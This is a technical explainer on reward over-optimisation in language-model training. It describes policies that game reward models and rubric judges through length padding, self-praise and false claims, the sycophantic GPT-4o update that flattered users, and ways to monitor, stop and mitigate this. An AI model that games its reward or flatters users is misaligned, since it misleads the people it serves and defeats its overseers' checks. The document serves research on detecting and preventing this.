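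In the few runs with a KL penalty, policies had a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence than those trained without one, but no higher true reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so its effect on quality was the same as stopping early. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao's team warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so it remains unclear whether the penalty does more than early stopping.

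### Why the true reward falls

Selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with score s, the average true reward is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope from regressing X on the score, which is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of the score. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score adds only two thirds of a point of true reward on average, so the proxy overstates the improvement. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind explains why the two curves separate, but it cannot make the true reward fall.

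Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they get, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They had seen other policies write very long answers when people wanted short ones.

One of their best-of-N examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the judge scored much lower. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the judge scored slightly above the sponge. The judge therefore also makes mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

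Even with a very accurate reward model, true reward can rise and then fall as optimisation continues. For example, a reward model might rank 99% of a policy's answers perfectly but score the other 1%, which are bad, above all the rest. If the true rewards of the 99% are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bad answers each have a true reward of −2, this reward model orders about 98% of pairs correctly.

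| N | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | −2.00 |

The error in the highest-scoring 1% of answers barely matters when N is small, because a few samples rarely include a bad answer. By N = 100, it has more than wiped out the gain from best-of-N sampling. If the reward model had instead misjudged the 1% of answers it scores lowest, best-of-N would hardly ever have picked one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares artificial patterns of error and also concludes that errors among the highest-scoring answers do more harm. With these errors, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

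### When a KL penalty may not help

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. The previous section described a proof by Kwa and colleagues that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach a huge proxy reward while staying close to its starting point, without any true improvement. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ and a policy raises it to 10/t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 but only 0.0024 nats at t = 100,000, so the KL penalty is smaller when the policy exploits more extreme errors.

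The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the same paper proves that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided the true reward has no upper bound. The open reward models the researchers tested looked light-tailed, so they suggest that Gao's curves arise because the errors depend on quality, though they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

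They give an example in which such dependence can hurt. True reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the mediocre answers in between it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the scores are unbiased. Yet extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors, so very strong selection ends with answers at most one standard deviation above average.

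### The same curve without a reward model

DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model. It treats λ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward, which it fits to the preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, used seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

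With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. IPO was the least affected of the methods, and the smallest model was affected more than the larger ones. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the formula. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

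The preference data leave most of the policy undetermined, which helps explain this. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the dataset contains two labels, one from a person who preferred the first answer to the second and one from a person who preferred the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives these two answers equal probability. It could give each of them half the time, or give each once in a million times and the unrated third answer the rest of the time.

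Rafailov and colleagues found that the usual training statistics did not reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

### Measurements on newer models

Recent experiments show the same pattern when a language model scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

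The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a matching run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so it would have been expensive to use for every training answer but was affordable for occasional checks.

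In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three leading models from different companies grade the answers. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to accept. In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of these that all three graders rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

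The weak judge's run also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong judge's run was still improving at its last checkpoint. Each configuration had only one run, so the exact steps could easily change with a different random seed.

The start of the decline varies by task and even by individual run. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research. During training, a copy of each model graded that model's answers, while a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the best checkpoint the researchers found, Qwen had achieved only 8% of the improvement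 possible with direct training on the expert's scores, and Haiku 39%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how a change in reward signals affected a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

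OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

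This can happen even when each signal is right in most cases. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary score by 1 point and raises its predicted user rating by 2. With weights of 0.8 on the primary score and 0.2 on the predicted rating, flattery lowers the total by 0.4, so training discourages it. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes flattery raise the total by 0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

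Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations in areas such as maths, coding and chat found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and it decided to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

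The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on the test even if it does not serve users better in the long run. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

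The company published no training curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the true reward first rose and then fell, as in Gao's experiments, or whether the new mix of signals was harmful from the start. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the first case.

### Signs to watch during a run

The most useful sign of over-optimisation is a second judge's score that falls while the training score rises. The size of the gap between the two scores is much less informative. As Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that always scores 10 points too low creates a gap but cannot turn a rising curve into a falling one. A second judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, and the best way to rule this out is to read some of the answers.

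A second judge can be falsely reassuring if it makes the same errors as the first. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model, and after about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This check takes little extra work and catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but it misses any bias that all the labellers share, because both models learn it.

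The same problem arises when two judges use the same rubric. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three graders preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, and only about 9% was for errors or other faults it should avoid. At least one judge should therefore assess the answer as a whole, without seeing the rubric.

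Public benchmarks can also fail to show the damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a judge with known biases, which they created by adding a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words. With the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the bonus raised the score from 8.5 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has some of the same biases they added.

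Human spot checks can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as the GPT-4o testers' unease shows, but they are too noisy to detect a slow decline. With 100 side-by-side comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so a real drop from 50% to 45% is hard to distinguish from chance. The same things can also fool both people and a reward model trained on their judgements. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it.

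Answer length is easy to track, and a steady rise without better content is a common symptom of over-optimisation. In Mahmoud's runs, answers became much longer and contained more false claims. However, a stable length is only weak evidence that over-optimisation is absent. Most of Wang's planted biases were unrelated to length, and Rafailov's team found that penalising length in DPO changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

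KL divergence is most useful for noticing sudden changes and comparing runs that use the same method and reward model. It rises throughout a normal run, with no visible turning point where quality peaks. A low value does not rule out over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit a few extreme errors in the reward model with little increase in KL divergence.

For rubric rewards, Mahmoud's team propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, sample answers, and calculate how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference per token,

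log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric).

The gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric. It is negative on average and moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three graders' score. With the weak judges, the training reward gave no signal to stop. But because the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, it probably cannot show that the rubric is incomplete.

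### A stopping rule

In some of their experiments, Ye and Benton had the expert grade about 100 of the policy's answers after every 50 training steps. If the average grade had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped and updated the training judge (a later section covers this update). They checked this often because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. A 600-step run would need about 1,200 graded answers.

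Checking much less often is risky. In Wang's experiments, the policy began to exploit the planted bias anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in two of the eight settings it never did, so a stopping point from an earlier run is an unreliable guide to the next one. Exploitation usually started earlier when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. In all but one of the affected runs, the shortcut's frequency then rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

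*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after a set number of consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. The rule wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but the runs were simulated, with the over-optimised ones modelled on Gao's curves. Real evaluations may be noisier. If quality has levelled off and each check has independent random error, three consecutive checks will show two declines by chance one time in six, and four will show three declines one time in 24. Stopping by mistake on such a plateau loses little, so two or three declines is a reasonable threshold.

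Stopping early can also work better than applying a KL penalty throughout training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by an automatic detector of reward hacking gave Llama2-7B a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training against the same reward model with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy even while the reward was still reliable.

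The developer can save a checkpoint about every 50 steps and have an independent judge grade its answers to 100 or more held-out prompts. Using the same prompts each time makes the checks easier to compare. Training stops after one large drop in the judge's score, or two to three smaller drops in a row. The developer then returns to the checkpoint with the best score. If two have similar scores, the developer picks the earlier one, because the table of Gao's curves shows that overshooting does more harm than stopping short.

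Picking the checkpoint with the best of a dozen noisy scores is a form of best-of-N selection, so the winning score will be too high on average. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts corrects this. People should also compare it with the starting model before release, using a list of specific faults such as flattery, false claims and padding, because a stopping rule can react only to faults that lower the score it uses.

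## Changing the training so that reward errors do less damage

Stopping at the right checkpoint keeps the best policy a run produces. Other methods try to improve that policy without collecting more preference data. They lower the scores of doubtful answers, weaken updates that depend on doubtful scores, steer training towards regions where the scores are more reliable, or adapt the reward model during the run. Some beat a tuned KL penalty by a few points in published tests, while others have not been compared fairly with one. All the tests below used automatic judges or answer keys instead of people. None of the methods can reliably correct errors in the preference labels.

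### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on identical comparisons and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The models extrapolate differently on answers unlike those in the data, so disagreement between them suggests that a score may be wrong.

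The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. A pessimistic ensemble instead uses the lowest score, or subtracts a multiple c of the variance between the models:

score = mean − c · variance.

In the following example, one of the five models greatly overrates answer B.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
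| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

B's mean score is 0.4 higher than A's, so RLOO with these two samples would make B more likely. After the subtraction, A's score is 0.44 higher, and the update makes A more likely instead. If B really were excellent and four of the models had scored it too low, pessimism would make the better answer less likely.

Both pessimistic scores depend on the scale of the reward models. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so c needs retuning for each new ensemble. The lowest score also depends on each model's zero point, which is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding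 a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Coste's team tested ensembles on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a larger reward model as the simulated judge. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final judge score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the team had flipped a quarter of the training labels. Neither pessimistic version over-optimised, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

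With PPO, the pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. The pessimistic ensembles did at least as well as a single reward model at every penalty weight tested, so their advantage is not the result of a badly chosen penalty for the single model.

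With an ensemble, several reward models must score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by using one reward model with three scoring layers. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the judge score was similar to that achieved with three separate reward models.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus a bias b shared by all the models, plus an independent error with standard deviation s. Averaging k models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to s/√k, so five models cut it by more than half, but the bias stays at b. Subtracting the variance between the models' scores does not remove the bias either, because a shared bias creates no disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the trained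 policy converges to the ideal policy for the biased average reward.

To compare reward models, Eisenstein's team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The training data for summaries and helpful dialogue were human comparisons. The accuracies of the 25 models on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when selecting the best of 16 sampled answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to give overly high scores to the answers the others selected.

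Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. They also gave a higher reward at the same KL divergence, so Eisenstein and colleagues regard ensembles and the KL penalty as complementary. In their experiments, using the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

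Policies still clearly hacked the reward even with the more diverse ensembles. Those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused set formats. In one example, every model in the ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question. The team evaluated the policies with a prompted language model and a larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons and so probably failed to detect some of the errors the ensemble members shared.

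### Steering training towards flat regions

Gradient regularisation needs only one reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy exploiting an error often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score only when it has a particular format. True quality rarely changes so abruptly between similar answers. The method therefore maximises

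J − (γ/2) · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty on steep gradients.

With a single parameter, the slope of this objective is J′ · (1 − γJ″). J″ is large and positive at the foot of a sharp peak, where the slope is getting steeper. If J′ is 1 and γ is 0.01, a J″ of 50 halves the step and a J″ of 200 reverses it. The step hardly changes on a gentle hill, where J″ is small. A language model has too many parameters to compute all the second derivatives, so the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly, computes a second gradient on the same answers and uses the difference between the two gradients instead.

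The link between sharpness and error depends on a lower bound on the reward model's loss. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.1, but the reward model's scores differ by more than 3. The expected Bradley-Terry loss on that pair then exceeds its minimum by at least 2 · (σ(3) − σ(0.1))², or about 0.37. Avoiding such pairs removes this source of error. The proof that flat regions contain few such pairs assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not describe text, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

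Ackermann's team trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was both the labeller of the comparisons and the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
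| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The comparison with a tuned KL penalty is reasonably fair, because the team tried five penalty weights for the two smaller policies and two for the largest, and used early stopping for every method. They also repeated the 1.5B pipeline with two other reward models, and gradient regularisation did better in all three comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The evidence from summarisation is less favourable. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, the method's best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty on the same task, although other settings may have differed.

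In another experiment, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems with access to the correct solutions. The answer key provided the true accuracy, so this test did not depend on a simulated judge. Without regularisation, a 1.5B-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. The team had not tuned the strength of either method for this task.

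The second gradient adds little to the total training time. In the team's maths runs, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularisation can still fail on a shared error if the reward changes smoothly. For example, if every extra sentence raises the score a little, very long answers can lie in a flat region of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could then encourage reward hacking, though they saw no such case.

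### Why resetting the reference policy helps

A reference reset replaces the frozen reference policy with the current policy at intervals during training. Applying the ideal solution from the first section k times gives

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x,y)/λ).

This is also the ideal policy for a single round with the penalty λ/k. On paper, then, resets only weaken the penalty.

Ackermann's team trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, using a simulated judge. GRPO with the best fixed KL penalty reached a win rate of 62.2%, and adding resets raised it to 78.1%. Lowering the penalty on a schedule that matched the formula also helped, but less than resets did. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, resets made almost no difference, with win rates of 82.0% against 82.5%.

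According to the team, resets regularise the gradient indirectly. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient grows. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers falls with it. The next round starts from this flatter region, and the new reference keeps the policy near it. This works only if training continues for some time after the reward stops rising. The team reset every 200 steps and found that longer rounds worked better but needed too much compute.

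The loss fell in these regions, but it can fall without the reward model ranking answers any better, because a wrong ranking has a lower loss when the two scores are closer together. The higher judge scores are stronger evidence that resets help.

Resets also mean that each round limits only the drift since the last reset. The total drift from the starting model can therefore keep growing, which may matter if the model has to keep its earlier abilities.

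### Weakening updates that could easily reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each answer's advantage and ask how small a change to the reward model would flip its sign. A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the score as w·h + b. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, the constant b cancels, so the advantage is

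A = w · (h − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign, which the paper calls the certified radius, is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the answer's radius. Suppose ε is 0.2. An answer with an advantage of 1 and a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 0.6. A more unusual answer with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 20 has a radius of only 0.1, so its advantage becomes −2 and training suppresses it, even though it scored higher than the first answer.

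The team deliberately set ε so that between 10% and 50% of the answers in each batch changed sign. The rule can also make an unusual answer more likely even if it scores slightly below average.

The table shows win rates at the end of training, according to simulated judges. The GRPO runs used a KL penalty but did not divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble subtracted the disagreement between three reward models.

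| Policy and task | GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the best result in five of the six settings. In the other, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, BSPO did best, with 78.3%. BSPO, from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), discourages answers that the earlier policy would hardly ever have written.

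The 39-point lead for Pythia 1B is misleading, because the GRPO runs had over-optimised by the end. At their best checkpoints, GRPO reached 55.8% and SignCert-PO 62.1%. The KL penalty may also have been poorly tuned. Ono and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between, while Ackermann's team searched between 0.03 and 0.08 and reached 62.2% with the same model, task and judge. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ackermann's reward model had learned from more than twice as many comparisons, but it is still unclear whether SignCert-PO beats a well-tuned penalty. Quality collapsed at a penalty weight of 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO, so the method cannot replace the penalty.

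The ensemble's poor results conflict with Coste's. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help, and neither paper's experiments explain the difference.

SignCert-PO adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the features anyway. It helped most when the reward model had learned from relatively few comparisons. But a small change to the scoring layer reveals only fragile judgements. If the labels consistently favoured long answers, the reward model may prefer them so strongly that such a change never flips the sign.

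### Reward models that adapt during the run

The methods so far leave the reward model unchanged while the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. To correct for this, Ono's team also tested retraining the reward model during the run, using importance weights to emphasise comparisons of answers the current policy is likely to write. In the Pythia 1B summary task, this raised GRPO's final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining the correction with SignCert-PO gave a win rate of 62.3%. Both results come from a single seed.

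*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that adapts the reward model at every step. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes for each token, into the reward model. A small added module extracts information from them and mixes it into the vector that determines the score. The original vector's share of this mix starts at 100% and then falls, but never below 60% or 70%, depending on the model.

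After each policy update, R2M trains only the added module and the scoring layer. It needs no new labels, because it treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss increases the score differences within the group.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, R2M raised RLOO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The win rate on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.3% to 81.6% with a Pythia 2.8B policy. Retraining the scoring layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval but lowered the summary result to 66.9%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4% on AlpacaEval, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

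R2M's weak point is that its reward model learns from its own rankings. If it ranks a flattering answer first, the next update trains it to favour flattery more strongly, so a systematic error could grow. The paper proves that using hidden states can lower an upper limit on the reward error, but this does not guarantee a smaller error. Its baselines also do not include a specially tuned KL penalty. R2M adds little computation, but it requires access to the internals of both models and some changes to the training software.

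### Which method suits which budget

A developer with a single reward model and little spare computation should first tune the KL weight, even if it mostly acts like early stopping, because several of the large gains above shrink or disappear when compared with a well-chosen weight. Gradient regularisation is the best next step. It has been tested most fairly against a tuned KL penalty, and it needs only scores, so it also works with a language model as the judge. SignCert-PO needs about as little computation and is worth trying when the reward model is small or has little training data, provided the developer can access the reward model's features.

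Reference resets are easy to add and need no extra models, but they require longer runs. With Ackermann's most accurate reward model for AlpacaFarm, resets had a win rate of 42.4%, slightly better than the 40.2% for gradient regularisation.

An ensemble makes most sense when memory is plentiful or when the developer plans to use best-of-N sampling, where Coste's results were strongest. Most developers can't pretrain several models from scratch, but they could build the reward models from different public ones. This may hurt PPO, since *RewardBench 2* found much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. One reward model with several scoring layers needs less memory, but its members share almost all their parameters and so probably most of their errors.

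R2M is harder to justify until other groups have compared it with a tuned KL penalty. Once people find a fault that all the reward models give high scores to, new human comparisons are a better use of money than a larger ensemble, if the budget allows them.

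## Measuring what training has made the model forget

Training against a reward model can damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover, and an average test score can hide the damage. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after a round of training. If 100 answers went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the score is unchanged, but the model has lost the answers to a tenth of the questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare the answers question by question.

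### Counting changed answers

Forgetting is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. Both are 10% in the example. The number of answers that change in each direction also helps to judge whether a small drop is real. If 120 of 1,000 answers change for the worse and 80 for the better, the score falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points (√200 ≈ 14 questions).

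On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are just luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so at accuracy a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the test. They estimate the share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after),

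and subtract it from the raw count. With four options and 70% accuracy, this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, which leaves 7% as forgetting. The model truly knew at most 60% of the answers, so it has lost about 12% of what it knew.

This correction can be too small. The formula gives a lucky guess the same 30% chance of being wrong the second time as any other answer. If the model still doesn't know the answer and guesses afresh, that chance is 75%, and 7.5% of the answers go from right to wrong without any change in knowledge. But a model may keep choosing the same option when it is unsure, which reduces chance changes. A developer can measure the noise directly by running the original model twice with different random seeds and counting the changes. To check their formula, Harmon's team counted only answers consistent across pairs of seeds, and found the same overall trends.

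### Training in several stages

When training has several stages, each with its own task, a table of accuracies shows when a loss happened. Let a(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after stage i, and let T be the number of stages. Then

average just after learning = (1/T) · Σ a(j,j)

average at the end = (1/T) · Σ a(T,j)

forgetting = average just after learning − average at the end.

Here is an invented example with three tasks.

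| Measured after | Summaries | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Stage 1: summaries | 80 | 38 | 30 |
| Stage 2: maths | 62 | 70 | 34 |
| Stage 3: coding | 68 | 61 | 60 |

Just after the model learns each task, its accuracies are 80, 70 and 60, an average of 70. At the end of training they are 68, 61 and 60, an average of 63, so forgetting is 7 points. Some researchers leave out the last task because no training follows it, which raises the figure to 10.5 points, the average loss on the other two.

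Forgetting can be low because the model learned little. A method that averages 60 just after learning and 58 at the end forgets only 2 points, but it produces a worse model than one that forgets more and still ends with a higher average. The final average should therefore be reported with the forgetting score. The full table also shows that maths training caused most of the drop in summarisation scores and that coding training reversed part of it. The formula leaves out abilities that no stage trains, so these need their own columns. For preferences, the entries can be win rates or scores from a judge, as long as the judge stays the same throughout.

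### What ordinary training pipelines forget

In a study first released in October 2025, Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after a stage of training, using nearly 30 such pairs and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They sampled answers of up to 32,768 tokens and ran each test with at least three seeds. The table gives their overall results, corrected for guessing.

| Training | Models | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) |
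|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ, R1 distillations | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
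| The same with much data, broad mix | OpenThinker | 2.9 to 12.6 | 5.3 to 9.7 |
| The same with much data, maths or code only | OpenMath2, Nemotron Code Reasoning | 14.9 to 28.8 | 4.2 to 6.7 |

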